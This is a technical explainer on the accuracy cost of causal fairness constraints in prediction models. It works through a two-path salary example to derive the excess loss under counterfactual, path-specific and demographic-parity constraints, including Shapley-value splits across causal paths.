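# The accuracy cost of causal fairness constraints, and how it changes with noise and penalty strength

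## Causal fairness constraints and how their cost is measured

A causal fairness constraint limits how much a protected attribute, such as race, sex or age, may influence a model's predictions through the process that generated the data. Researchers have proposed various constraints of this kind since about 2017, mostly for hiring, lending, insurance and criminal justice. A model that meets one usually predicts less accurately than a model trained for accuracy alone, because the attribute and its consequences carry information about the outcome. The size of the loss can matter in court. *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2024) cites rulings of the European Court of Justice in which evidence of lost accuracy helped to establish business necessity, the legal ground on which an employer may rely on a variable that correlates with a protected attribute.

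### Why leaving out the attribute is not enough

In the main example of Plečko and Bareinboim, a government agency wants to use 2018 data from the US Census Bureau to predict what starting salaries new employees should get. The data record each person's sex, age, race and nationality, along with education, marital and family status, and details of their work. Suppose the agency does not want sex to affect the proposed salary. Deleting the column for sex before training leaves much of its influence in place, and a model with three variables is enough to show how.

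Let X be sex (0 for a woman, 1 for a man), W years of work experience and Y salary in thousands of dollars, with W and Y both counted from some baseline. The variables arise as follows:

X = 0 or 1, each with probability 1/2

W = βX + ε_W

Y = αX + γW + ε_Y

The noise terms ε_W and ε_Y are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and variances σ_W² and σ². Plečko and Bareinboim use this two-path example with unspecified coefficients. For illustration, let α = 2, β = 2, γ = 1 and σ_W² = 1. Men have two more years of experience on average, each year of experience adds $1,000 to pay, and a man earns $2,000 more than a woman with the same experience. The average pay gap is 2 + 2 × 1 = 4, or $4,000.

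With both inputs available, the most accurate prediction is 2X + W. Without X, the best-fitting straight line in W has a slope equal to the covariance of W and Y divided by the variance of W, which is 3/2 = 1.5. The model therefore adds $1,500 to the predicted salary for each year of experience, although the true return is $1,000. The extra $500 arises because people with more experience are more likely to be men, and men earn more. Predicted salaries still differ by 1.5 × 2 = 3, or $3,000, between men and women, compared with $2,000 if the slope had stayed at its true value of 1. The additional $1,000 is half of the $2,000 that men receive for being men, and it now enters the prediction through experience.

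Deleting the protected attribute can even create a disparity where none existed. In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) describe a car insurer that predicts accidents from whether a customer drives a red car. In their example, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive or accident-prone than anyone else, so an insurer that uses only colour overcharges them. The fair predictor needs race as an input so that it can subtract the part of the preference associated with race. In a linear model, the remainder is exactly the aggressiveness the insurer wanted to measure.

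### Structural causal models and the three kinds of effect

Both stories depend on knowing which variable influences which. The usual way to write this down is a structural causal model: a set of equations that gives each variable as a function of its direct causes and a background term, together with a probability distribution for the background terms. The three equations above are such a model. Unlike ordinary regression equations, they have a direction, so changing X changes W but changing W does not change X.

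The direction makes it possible to calculate the result of an intervention, which replaces the equation for one variable with a fixed value and keeps the other equations. In the two-path example, setting X to 1 for everybody gives an average W of 2 and an average Y of 4, and setting X to 0 makes both averages 0. The total causal effect of X on Y is therefore 4, part of it direct (X → Y) and part of it through W (X → W → Y). W is a mediator, a variable that is influenced by the protected attribute and influences the outcome.

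The direct effect is the change in salary when X goes from 0 to 1 in the equation for Y but W keeps the value it would have had with X = 0. Salary rises by α = 2. The indirect effect is the change in salary when only W responds to the change in X. Salary rises by βγ = 2.

The association between an attribute and an outcome may also have a third component, the spurious effect, which comes from background factors that influence both. The two-path example has none, because X is a coin toss. In the census data, age, race and nationality could be such factors. Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, constructed an example in which the spurious effect almost completely hides the effect of the protected attribute. That attribute is a prior conviction, on which some US states forbid employers to discriminate, and gender influences both convictions and hiring. In their invented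 data, employers hire 5.95% of applicants with a conviction and 5.15% of those without. These rates are similar because nearly all the convicted applicants are men, whom the employers favour. If convictions were assigned at random, the employers would hire 3.5% of applicants with a conviction and 12.5% of those without.

### Which influence a constraint rules out

Kusner and colleagues proposed the strictest of the common conditions. A predictor Ŷ is counterfactually fair if, for every person, the distribution of the prediction would be the same had that person's protected attribute been different, with everything the attribute influences changed accordingly. In symbols, with X for the protected attribute, W for the other observed variables, and Ŷ(x′) for the prediction after an intervention that sets X to x′:

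P(Ŷ(x) = y | W = w, X = x) = P(Ŷ(x′) = y | W = w, X = x), for all y and all values x′

The check for counterfactual fairness has three steps. For a woman with three years of experience in the two-path example, the first step is to infer her background term from what is known about her, ε_W = 3 − 2 × 0 = 3. The second is to set X to 1, and the third is to recompute everything downstream, which gives her 2 + 3 = 5 years of experience as a man. The most accurate predictor, 2X + W, gives 3 for her and 7 for her counterfactual self. The line fitted to W alone gives predictions that are 3 apart. A predictor that uses W − 2X, her experience relative to what is usual for her sex, gives 3 in both cases and so is counterfactually fair. Kusner and colleagues prove that any function of variables the protected attribute does not influence, including background terms, is counterfactually fair.

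Counterfactual fairness rules out both routes in the example. An employer may reply that experience is a legitimate reason to pay someone more, however they came to have it. Nabi and Shpitser allow for this by defining discrimination as the attribute's effect along disallowed paths, and they let people who know the domain choose the paths. For example, a fitness test that men pass more often may be a fair basis for hiring construction workers but not accountants. Nabi and Shpitser's constraint keeps the effect along the disallowed paths between a lower and an upper bound, and setting both to zero removes it. Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, apply the same idea to individuals, so that a decision is fair to someone if it would have been the same had their attribute been different along the unfair paths only. In the kind of reoffending predictor that Edström,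 Barros and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning*, age and race must not affect the risk score directly but are allowed to affect it through the number of prior offences.

In the salary example, such a path-specific constraint might block X → Y and permit X → W → Y. The predictor W + 1 and the line with slope 1.5 then both have a direct effect of zero, but the steeper line has an indirect effect of 3, compared with 2 in the data. Plečko and Bareinboim therefore also require the attribute to have the same effect on the prediction as on the outcome along every permitted path. This excludes the steeper line and keeps W + 1.

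Demographic parity, an older and simpler criterion, holds when the predictions have the same distribution in every group, P(Ŷ | X = 0) = P(Ŷ | X = 1). It compares groups without a causal model, whereas the conditions above compare the attribute's effects along causal paths. Silva (2024) showed in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* that neither demographic parity nor counterfactual fairness implies the other in general.

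The size of a gap between groups reveals little about its cause, as two models in Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), *Causal Fairness Analysis*, show. Both reproduce the gap of 14 percentage points between male and female applicants that the paper gives for admissions to the University of California, Berkeley. In the first model, the university ignores gender. It admits 80% of applicants to science departments and 10% of applicants to the arts and humanities, and 70% of men but only 50% of women choose science. In the second model, the department makes no difference, and the university admits 24% of men and 10% of women. A constraint that blocks the direct path from gender to admission would change nothing at the first university but would change every decision rule at the second.

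### Measuring the cost

The usual measure of error for a numerical prediction is the mean squared error, the average of (Y − Ŷ)². The conditional mean, which is the average outcome among people with the same inputs, minimizes this error. In the two-path example, the conditional mean is 2X + W, and its mean squared error is σ², the variance of the noise, which is the part of salary that cannot be predicted from the inputs.

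Whether a given σ² is large depends on the variance of the predictable part of the outcome. *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso* (Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani, 2017) defines the signal-to-noise ratio as the variance of the conditional mean divided by the noise variance. At a ratio of s, the best predictor explains a share s/(1 + s) of the variance in the outcome. The predictable part of salary in the example has a variance of 5, so the best predictor explains half of the variance when σ² = 5 (a ratio of 1) and a fifth when σ² = 20 (a ratio of 0.25). Hastie and colleagues report that, in their experience, a share of one half is rare in noisy observational data and one fifth is more typical, so σ² = 20 is probably the more realistic setting.

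The accuracy cost of a constraint is the excess loss, which is the constrained predictor's loss minus the unconstrained predictor's. Under the constraint that blocks the direct path and preserves the effect through experience, the best predictor is W + 1, where the 1 spreads the direct pay gap evenly over everybody. Apart from noise, this predictor is $1,000 too low for every man and $1,000 too high for every woman, so its mean squared error is σ² + 1 and the excess loss is 1. For squared error, the excess loss also equals the average squared distance between the constrained predictor and the conditional mean, which is 1 here because W + 1 always differs from 2X + W by exactly 1.

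In terms of the coefficients, this cost is α²/4. Plečko and Bareinboim report α²/2, which would be 2 here, because their linear predictors have no constant term and so cannot spread the gap. A practitioner would nearly always include the constant.

So far the constraint has been exact: the direct effect must be zero. A neural network is difficult to train under an exact constraint of this kind, and in practice developers often use a penalty. They minimise

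prediction loss + λ × (size of the fairness violation)

where the penalty weight λ sets how heavily a violation counts against prediction error. Plečko and Bareinboim measure the violation by squared deviations from the required effects. Edström and colleagues use two weights, one for influence that remains along blocked paths and one for distortion along permitted paths. A penalty buys partial compliance. If the salary predictor has the form c + aX + W and the penalty is λa², the best choice is a = 2/(1 + 4λ). At λ = 1 a direct effect of 0.4 remains out of the original 2, and the excess loss is 0.64 where the exact constraint costs 1. No finite λ brings the direct effect all the way to zero. Two studies that both report "the cost of fairness" may therefore have bought different amounts of it.

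The excess loss of 1 is a population quantity, calculated with known coefficients, so more data would not reduce it. Population excess loss cannot be negative, because someone training without the constraint could also choose the constrained predictor. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions*, derived the smallest population excess loss possible under exact counterfactual fairness.

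A model fitted to a finite sample also has estimation error, which, unlike the population cost, shrinks with more data. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues, 2026) treats the two separately. It first derives the best counterfactually fair predictor for the whole population, then analyses a method that approximates it by adjusting an existing model's outputs using n further records. The bounds on the estimation error and on the remaining unfairness both fall roughly as n^(−1/3), so halving them takes about eight times as many records. An experiment on real data measures the population cost and the estimation error together, and in a small sample chance can make the accuracy cost look smaller than it is, or even make the constrained model look more accurate than the unconstrained one.

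In the salary example, a single coefficient, α, determined the excess loss only because the constraint blocked one path, held the return on experience at its true value and applied exactly, and because the equations were linear and known. Each of those conditions can change, and so can σ². Excess loss is also measured against recorded salaries, which include the $2,000 that men receive for being men.

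## The smallest possible loss under exact counterfactual fairness

In the salary example, blocking only the direct path raises the loss by 1. Counterfactual fairness raises it more because it also prohibits sex from influencing the prediction through experience. Zhou and colleagues derived the smallest excess loss any predictor can have under this stricter condition. It depends on the group sizes and on how much a person's expected outcome changes when the protected attribute and everything it influences change. In the salary example, it is 4.

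### Pairing each person with a counterfactual

Let X be a protected attribute with two values, W the other inputs, and U a background variable that X does not influence. The result rests on two assumptions:

1. X and U are independent, so U has the same distribution in both groups.
2. Within each group, W and U determine each other exactly. Mathematicians call such a relation invertible.

The two-path example satisfies both. There U = ε_W = W − βX, and the counterfactual of the woman with three years of experience is a man with five. Because of invertibility, each person has exactly one such counterfactual. Zhou and colleagues show that a predictor is then counterfactually fair if and only if it gives a person and their counterfactual the same prediction, so a fair predictor can depend only on U.

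### The best fair predictor

Write m(w, x) for the conditional mean of Y given the inputs w and x. Write w′ for the value W would have had if the person had belonged to the other group. The best fair predictor is

Ŷ(w, x) = P(X = x) · m(w, x) + P(X = 1 − x) · m(w′, 1 − x)

The predictor with the smallest loss under exact counterfactual fairness averages the best prediction for the person and the best prediction for their counterfactual, weighting each by its group's share of the population.

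The proof treats each value of U separately. Everyone with U = u must get the same prediction, and for squared error the best single prediction is their average outcome, E[Y | U = u]. Because X and U are independent, the two groups have the same shares among these people as in the whole population, so this average equals the weighted sum above. Repeating this for every u gives the whole predictor. The same predictor is optimal for a yes-or-no outcome and cross-entropy (the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened), because the best single probability is again the average.

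For the woman with three years of experience, the unconstrained prediction is 3, and for her male counterfactual it is 7, so the best fair prediction for both is 5. In general, the best fair predictor is W − 2X + 2. The predictor W − 2X is also exactly fair, but it is $4,000 too low for every man, which adds 8 to the average loss. Adding the constant 2 splits the error between men and women and halves the added loss.

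Kusner and colleagues had already proposed training a model on U. With unlimited data and the true U, this gives the same predictor, because the best function of U is E[Y | U]. The averaging formula lets a developer use an existing model without retraining it, by averaging its outputs for the person and the counterfactual. If the counterfactuals are correct, the result is exactly fair even when the model is poor, but errors in the estimated counterfactuals reduce both fairness and accuracy.

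### What it costs

For squared loss, the smallest excess loss is

Var(X) · E_U[(E[Y | U, X = 1] − E[Y | U, X = 0])²]

The expression in brackets, D, is the difference the attribute makes to the expected outcome of people with the same U. If p is the share of people with X = 1, the best fair predictor changes the prediction by (1 − p)D for that group and by pD for everybody else. The mean squared change is p(1 − p)²D² + (1 − p)p²D², which simplifies to p(1 − p)D², where p(1 − p) is the variance of X.

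In the two-path example, D is the total causal effect, α + βγ, for everybody. X is a fair coin with variance 1/4, so the smallest loss is

(α + βγ)²/4

The formula gives 1.0 when all parameters are 1, and 16/4 = 4 with the salary figures (α = β = 2 and γ = 1). The noise variance σ² does not appear in the formula, but it affects how much accuracy the constraint removes. The fair predictor captures only 1 of the 5 units of predictable variance, so at σ² = 20 the share of variance explained falls from 20% to 4%.

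The factor p(1 − p) keeps the average loss from the constraint low when one group is small, but that group's predictions change most. If women were 10% of the workforce, the smallest loss would be 0.09 × 16 = 1.44. The fair predictor would raise women's predicted salaries by $3,600 and lower men's by $400, and women would account for 90% of the loss.

Each person's effect is squared before averaging, so for the same average effect, the added loss is larger when the attribute affects people differently. In one of the test models that Zhou and colleagues use, W = X + U and Y = W³ + U + noise, where U is a standard normal variable. The attribute X raises the expected outcome by 1 + 3U + 3U², which is 4 on average. If the effect were 4 for everyone, the added loss with a fair coin would be 4, as in the salary example. Because the effect varies, the added loss is 43/4 = 10.75. An attribute that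 helps some people and harms others equally can have an average effect of zero, but removing its influence still adds loss.

For cross-entropy, the smallest excess loss is the conditional mutual information I(X; Y | U), the average reduction in cross-entropy when someone who knows U also learns X. Suppose that, at every value of U, an employer hires 80% of men and 40% of women, and that the groups are equally large. The unconstrained model predicts these rates, and its average cross-entropy is 0.587. The fair model must predict 60% for everyone, which raises the cross-entropy to 0.673, so the excess loss is 0.086. Unlike the excess squared loss, the excess cross-entropy also changes with the noise in the outcome.

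### A lower bound for every method

Both formulas are lower bounds for all methods. The proof minimises the loss over every function of W and X, so no penalty, model architecture or training procedure can produce an exactly fair predictor with a smaller population loss. If a study reports a smaller excess loss, its predictor is not exactly fair, its data do not follow the assumed causal model, or its finite-sample estimate is low by chance.

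An exactly fair predictor can easily do worse than the bound, as four of them show in the salary example:

| Exactly fair predictor | Excess loss |
|---|---|
| W − 2X + 2 (the best one) | 4 |
| Best fair function of W alone | 4.999 |
| The average salary for everyone | 5 |
| W − 2X | 8 |

The second row applies when the model is not given a person's sex. A woman with three years of experience has a male counterfactual with five, so a fair model must make the same prediction for both. Because the model cannot distinguish women from men, this applies to everyone with three or five years, and in general it must give the same prediction for W and W + 2. Its predictions therefore repeat every two years, which makes it almost useless. Guessing the attribute from the other inputs does not reliably solve this. For demographic parity, Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of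 Relaxed Fair Regression*, report that predictors that estimate the attribute and then correct for it generally fail to equalise the groups.

### When the assumptions fail

Independence of X and U fails if some background factor is related to both. Suppose men are 80% of the people with above-median U and 20% of the rest, while the equations for experience and salary stay the same. The best prediction is still E[Y | U], but the weights in the average are now the groups' shares among people with the same U. The smallest squared loss becomes E_U[Var(X | U) · D²], which is 0.16 × 16 = 2.56. The average with fixed weights of one half is still fair, but it is no longer the best because its squared loss is still 4.

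The loss is lower because U now carries information about sex, and counterfactual fairness allows a predictor to use anything that sex does not influence. The people who imposed the constraint may not have intended this. Kusner and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which race is a protected attribute but the mother's race is not, so a fair predictor may use the mother's race. They argue that the list of protected attributes is at fault and should include the mother's race.

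A failure of invertibility can increase the loss much more. Take a test score W that has a standard normal distribution in both groups, and let Y = W + noise. Let ρ be the correlation between a person's score and the score the same person would have had in the other group. If ρ = 1, the two scores are identical, so the score itself is a fair predictor and the constraint adds no loss. If ρ = 0.99, a woman with a score of 1 would probably have scored near 0.99 as a man, but any other score is possible. An exactly fair predictor must therefore give her the same prediction for every score she might have had. Only a constant predictor does this, and it adds 1 to the loss, which is the entire predictable variance.

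The two cases produce identical data, because we never observe both scores for the same person. Silva uses normally distributed scores like these to distinguish demographic parity from counterfactual fairness, and points out that even an experiment could not show which model of the scores is right. The lower bound therefore depends on a causal model that is partly untestable.

*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) proves a similar result about decisions. Under one prominent causal definition of fairness, a college would have to admit all applicants with the same probability, whatever their qualifications. The argument is simplest when there are finitely many scores and every applicant could have had any of them in the other group. The applicant with the highest chance of admission must then have the same chance, on average, across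 all those possible scores. The average can be that high only if each of those scores gives the same highest chance. The result doesn't apply to the two-path example because sex shifts everyone's experience by the same two years.

Zhou and colleagues concede that invertibility may be restrictive, but they expect a strong statistical link between W and U to be enough in practice. The test-score example supports this only for approximate fairness. At ρ = 0.99, predicting with W does not increase the loss, and the predictions for a person and their counterfactual differ by only 0.11 on average. Requiring the two predictions to be identical increases the loss by 1.

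### Counterfactuals with fresh noise

Another response to leftover noise is to change what the counterfactual holds fixed. In Generali Lince and colleagues' setting, a student's coursework depends on gender, ability and luck, such as a neighbour who disturbs the student's homework. They keep the student's ability fixed but redraw the luck, both in the counterfactual and for the student's actual gender. Counterfactual fairness then amounts to demographic parity at each level of ability, meaning that predictions for equally able students must have the same distribution in every group. This is a weaker guarantee for the individual, whose prediction may still differ from the counterfactual one because of luck.

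Their closed-form solution requires that ability be independent of the protected attribute and that a known function recover ability exactly from the attribute and the other inputs. The unconstrained predictions must also be bounded, and within each group and ability level, no single predicted value can have positive probability, so that ranks are unambiguous.

The best fair predictor ranks a student's unconstrained prediction among those of students in the same group with the same ability. It then averages the unconstrained predictions at that rank across all groups, at the same ability, weighting each group by its population share. For example, if a woman's unconstrained prediction is at the 70th percentile for women of her ability, her fair prediction is the weighted average of the 70th-percentile predictions for women and men of that ability.

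The unfairness measure uses the squared Wasserstein-2 distance, which for two distributions of numbers is the average squared gap between values at the same rank. At a given ability level, unfairness is the smallest possible weighted average of the squared distances from the groups' prediction distributions to one common distribution. For two groups with weights p and 1 − p, this is p(1 − p) times the squared distance between their distributions. Total unfairness is the average over all ability levels.

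The proposition in the main text gives the unfairness of the unconstrained predictor as an upper bound on the smallest excess loss. The proof in the appendix shows that the two are equal. Without luck, each group's distribution at a given ability is a single point, the squared distance becomes D², and the smallest excess loss matches the squared-loss formula of Zhou and colleagues.

### Comparison with demographic parity

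*Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* (Chzhen, Denis and colleagues, 2020) had already derived the smallest excess loss for regression under demographic parity. With two groups, it is p(1 − p) times the squared Wasserstein-2 distance between the groups' distributions of the conditional mean. This is the same kind of distance as under counterfactual fairness, but calculated once for whole groups instead of separately at each level of U. The result assumes that the model may use the attribute and that the groups' distributions have densities.

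When X and U are independent and W determines U within each group, the smallest possible loss under demographic parity is never larger than under counterfactual fairness. A predictor that depends only on U has the same distribution in both groups, so every counterfactually fair predictor also satisfies demographic parity. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves this implication for a model of the Berkeley admissions without confounding, meaning without background factors that influence both gender and the other variables. Demographic parity lets the developer match members of the two groups in any way, and matching by rank gives the smallest loss, whereas counterfactual fairness requires the matching given by the causal model.

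In the salary example, the two matchings are the same. A woman with median experience for her sex would have had median experience as a man, and both constraints raise the smallest possible loss by 4. The matchings differ in a simulation by Generali Lince and colleagues, where ability is uniform between 0 and 1. The score is luck, between −0.5 and 0.5, plus ability in one group and minus ability in the other. The outcome is the score plus a tiny amount of noise. At ability u, the groups' scores are 2u apart, so counterfactual fairness raises the loss by the average of (2u)²/4, which is 1/3. The overall distributions of scores have the same shape and are 1 apart, so demographic parity raises the loss by 1/4.

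The simulation's results agree with these values. The root mean squared error was about 101 times that of the unconstrained model under counterfactual fairness and about 85 times under demographic parity, compared with 100 and 87 from the formulas. The multiples are so large only because the unconstrained model predicts almost perfectly. A model trained on ability alone, which ignores luck, had 111 times the unconstrained model's error. The demographic parity predictor had the lower error of the two constrained models, but it kept a quarter of the original violation of counterfactual fairness.

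## How the loss depends on which causal paths are blocked

Counterfactual fairness blocks every causal route from the attribute to the prediction, including routes that nobody objects to. An employer who may base pay on experience but not on sex needs to know how much blocking each route increases the loss. Plečko and Bareinboim calculate this by building one predictor for every combination of blocked and permitted effects and comparing the losses.

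### One predictor for each set of blocked effects

The method assumes a causal diagram called the Standard Fairness Model. The protected attribute X influences the mediators W and the outcome Y. Background factors Z, such as age, may be related to X and may influence both W and Y. No unmeasured factor confounds these relations. X is then associated with Y through a direct effect, an indirect effect through W and a spurious effect through Z.

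For any set S of these effects, the S-fair predictor is the function of X, Z and W with the smallest expected loss that meets two conditions:

- Every effect in S is zero on the predictions.
- Every effect outside S is as large on the predictions as on the real outcome.

If S is empty, the conditional mean meets both conditions, so the constraint costs nothing.

Earlier work on path-specific fairness left permitted effects free to change. Keeping them at their real size prevents the amplification seen earlier in the line with slope 1.5. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2023) gives another reason to do this. Predictive parity requires that people with the same prediction have the same distribution of outcomes in every group. No predictor can satisfy both predictive parity and demographic parity unless the attribute and the outcome are unrelated. Blocking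 every effect leads to demographic parity, and permitting every effect at its real size leads to predictive parity. Choosing which effects count as business necessity places a predictor between these two.

The two-path example has no background factors Z, so only the direct and indirect effects matter. A linear predictor c + aX + gW has a direct effect of a and an indirect effect of gβ. Therefore, a is 0 if the direct effect is blocked and α if it is permitted. Likewise, g is 0 if the indirect effect is blocked and γ if it is permitted. Only the constant c remains free, and the best c makes the average prediction equal the average outcome.

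The arithmetic is easiest when α, β, γ and σ_W² all equal 1. A man then earns $1,000 more than a woman with the same experience, men have one more year of experience on average, and each year adds $1,000. The last column of the table uses the earlier salary figures (α = β = 2, γ = σ_W² = 1).

| Blocked effects | Predictor, all parameters 1 | Excess loss | All parameters 1 | Salary figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
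| None | X + W | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Direct | W + 0.5 | α²/4 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Indirect | X + 0.5 | β²γ²/4 + γ²σ_W² | 1.25 | 2 |
| Both | 1 | (α + βγ)²/4 + γ²σ_W² | 2 | 5 |

Each excess loss is the variance of the terms the predictor omits, which are αX in the second row, γW in the third and αX + γW in the last. With both effects blocked, a linear predictor can only be a constant. A non-linear predictor can do better because the conditions apply only to population averages. *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (Nabi and Benkeser, 2024) derives the best predictors under such constraints without assuming linearity.

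Plečko and Bareinboim's formulas for this example omit the constant, and their cross term, αβγ/2, appears to treat X and W as independent. Direct calculation without a constant gives a cross term of αβγ. With all parameters equal to 1, their formula gives a loss of 2.5 from blocking both effects, but the correct value is 3 without a constant and 2 with one.

### Splitting the total between the paths

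The path-specific excess loss of moving from a set S of blocked effects to a larger set S′ is the loss of the S′-fair predictor minus the loss of the S-fair predictor. The total excess loss is the loss with everything blocked minus the loss with nothing blocked. If a developer blocks one effect at a time, the path-specific excess losses add up to the total because the intermediate losses cancel.

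How much blocking each path adds to the loss depends on the order in which the paths are blocked. In the example with all parameters equal to 1, blocking the direct effect first adds 0.25 to the loss, and then blocking the indirect effect adds 1.75. In the opposite order, blocking the indirect effect adds 1.25 and blocking the direct effect adds 0.75. The total is 2 in both orders, but blocking the direct effect adds three times as much when it comes last.

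The two effects overlap because both contribute to the pay gap between the same two groups. Predictions miss half of the $2,000 average gap when only the direct effect is blocked, and all of it when both are. Squared error penalises one error of $2,000 more than two separate errors of $1,000. The extra loss is αβγ/2, or 0.5 here, and is attributed to whichever effect is blocked last.

The overlap can also be negative. Suppose α = −1, so that women earn $1,000 more than men with the same experience, while men's additional year of experience is still worth $1,000. Average pay is then equal. Blocking only the indirect effect gives a loss of 1.25, and blocking the direct effect as well reduces the loss to 1. The predictor that blocks only the indirect effect must keep the direct effect at its real size, so it wrongly predicts that women earn $1,000 more on average. Removing the direct effect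 corrects this error. A path-specific excess loss can therefore be negative, even though the population excess loss over the unconstrained predictor cannot.

To get one number per effect, Plečko and Bareinboim average the cost of each effect over all possible orders. They prove that this average is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. In the example, the direct effect is assigned (0.25 + 0.75)/2 = 0.5 and the indirect effect (1.75 + 1.25)/2 = 1.5. In symbols, the shares are

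direct: α²/4 + αβγ/4

indirect: β²γ²/4 + αβγ/4 + γ²σ_W²

so the overlap is split equally.

The direct, indirect and spurious effects can be blocked in six orders, which involve eight predictors. Each effect's share is a weighted average of the loss added by blocking it, with a weight of 1/3 when it is blocked first, 1/3 when it is blocked last, and 1/6 for each of the two cases in which it is blocked second. Plečko and Bareinboim mention a simpler alternative that weights all four cases equally, but it does not satisfy Shapley's axioms, and its shares would generally not add up to the total.

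The same method works when every mediator and every background factor counts as a separate path, but the number of predictors doubles with each added path. Ten paths need 1,024 predictors, each trained under its own constraints. In their experiments, Plečko and Bareinboim train small neural networks and choose the penalty weight by binary search.

The Shapley average divides the total loss among the effects, but a developer who blocks only some of them incurs a different loss. An employer who blocks the direct effect and keeps the indirect one loses 0.25, not 0.5. The relevant number for that decision is the excess loss of the predictor the employer will use.

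### The causal fairness/utility ratio

Blocking an effect usually also narrows the gap between the groups' average predictions. Plečko and Bareinboim therefore divide the average change in this gap by the average excess loss, with both averages taken over all orders in which the effects can be blocked. They call the result the causal fairness/utility ratio.

With all parameters equal to 1, the unconstrained predictions for men and women differ by 2 on average. Blocking either the direct or the indirect effect reduces this gap by 1, whatever the order. The ratio of the change in the gap to the added loss is −1/0.5 = −2 for the direct effect and −1/1.5 ≈ −0.67 for the indirect effect, so blocking the direct effect reduces the gap three times as much per unit of added loss. The direct effect also had the best ratio on the census data.

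In general, the ratio for the direct effect in this model is −4/(α + βγ). If σ_W² were zero, the indirect effect would have exactly the same ratio. Its worse ratio comes entirely from the term γ²σ_W², which adds to the loss without changing the gap. (The ratios printed in the paper's own linear example do not follow from its loss formulas. For the direct effect it gives −1/α, where its own terms give −2/α.)

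The ratio depends on the scale of the outcome, because the gap grows in proportion to the effects while squared loss grows with their square. Measuring salaries in dollars instead of thousands of dollars would divide every ratio by 1,000, so the ratio can rank paths within one dataset but cannot be used to compare datasets. Its sign depends on which group is coded 1. The ratio is also defined as zero whenever the average loss is zero, which can hide a real change. In the example with α = −1, the direct effect's average loss is (0.25 − 0.25)/2 = 0, so its ratio is 0, but blocking it alone raises the loss by 0.25 and creates a $1,000 gap in predicted pay where none existed.

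The ratio also depends on the causal diagram. Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms*, calculated it for gender and death in records of 299 heart-failure patients. They used one diagram drawn up with a clinical expert and another that an algorithm inferred from the data. Under the expert's diagram, the ratio was positive for the indirect and spurious effects and negative for the direct effect. Under the inferred diagram, it was strongly negative for the spurious effect and close to zero for the other two.

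One reason is that the algorithm kept only one mediator, the share of blood the heart pumps out with each beat, and moved every other covariate from the indirect to the spurious effect. But there was too little data for a firm conclusion about either diagram. Under the expert's diagram, the estimated direct effect of gender on death was −6.88% and the indirect effect −4.48%, with standard deviations above 39%.

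### Why counterfactual fairness costs less than blocking both paths

With all parameters equal to 1, the smallest excess loss under counterfactual fairness is (α + βγ)²/4 = 1, half that of the linear predictor that blocks both effects. The difference is γ²σ_W², the part of the variance in pay that comes from people's own variation in experience.

The best counterfactually fair predictor is W − X + 1, which uses a person's experience relative to what is usual for their sex. Its direct effect of −1 and indirect effect of +1 cancel, so a person's prediction would be the same had their sex been different. Path blocking requires each effect to be zero separately. A linear predictor must then give W zero weight, so it loses both the personal part of experience and the part that sex explains.

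The two constraints compare different people. If a woman and a man both have three years of experience, the predictor W − X + 1 gives $4,000 above the baseline for her and $3,000 for him, because three years is further above the women's average than the men's. Counterfactual fairness allows this difference because it compares the woman with herself as a man, who would have had four years of experience and the same prediction. As Kusner and colleagues discuss in their supplement, a counterfactually fair predictor can vary with the attribute among people who have the same W, because those people have different background terms.

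The man might object that a woman with an identical record gets a higher salary prediction because of her sex. In *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, Plečko and Bareinboim associate direct effects with disparate treatment, the legal doctrine that prohibits using the protected attribute in a decision. Blocking both effects removes his objection, but a linear model then predicts the same salary for everyone.

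Chiappa and Gillam analysed the same loss of information in a larger linear model. Nabi and Shpitser's method averages over all variables that the attribute influences along unfair paths, so it discards the information those variables carry about the individual. Instead, Chiappa and Gillam estimate each person's noise terms, recompute the affected variables with the unfair influence removed, and predict from the corrected values. In the two-path example with both paths unfair, the corrected experience is W − βX, which the counterfactually fair predictor also uses.

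The comparison used the Adult dataset, a common test for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, with records of 48,842 people. The aim was to remove the effect of sex that runs directly or through marital status. The averaging method averages over marital status, education and work, which leaves only sex, age and nationality as inputs. It was 72% accurate, compared with 82% without a constraint.

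The correction method reached 80% accuracy after 8,000 training steps and 79% after 15,000. By then, a measure of how far the noise term for marital status still depended on sex had fallen by more than 99%. After 20,000 steps, accuracy was down to 74%, the level of a dummy classifier according to Chiappa and Gillam. The distributions of the estimated noise terms became simpler during training, with fewer peaks. Chiappa and Gillam could not tell whether this necessarily follows from making the distributions similar for men and women or is a drawback of their penalty. The experiment supports the idea that correcting mediators preserves useful information, but it does not show how much accuracy the method reliably keeps.

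### What determines the size of the cost

In the next table, one parameter of the two-path example varies at a time while the others stay at 1. When the groups differ in size, the attribute's variance p(1 − p) replaces the factor 1/4 in all the formulas.

| Change | Direct blocked | Indirect blocked | Both blocked | Counterfactual fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 1.25 | 2 | 1 |
| Direct effect doubled (α = 2) | 1 | 1.25 | 3.25 | 2.25 |
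| One group only 10% of people | 0.09 | 1.09 | 1.36 | 0.36 |
| Personal variation in experience quadrupled (σ_W² = 4) | 0.25 | 4.25 | 5 | 1 |
| Small difference in experience (β = 0.1) | 0.25 | 1.0025 | 1.3025 | 0.3025 |

The loss from blocking a path is proportional to the square of the path's strength, so doubling the direct effect quadruples the loss from blocking it. If the indirect effect is blocked too, the loss is proportional to the square of the two effects' sum, so it is larger when they have the same sign than when they have opposite signs.

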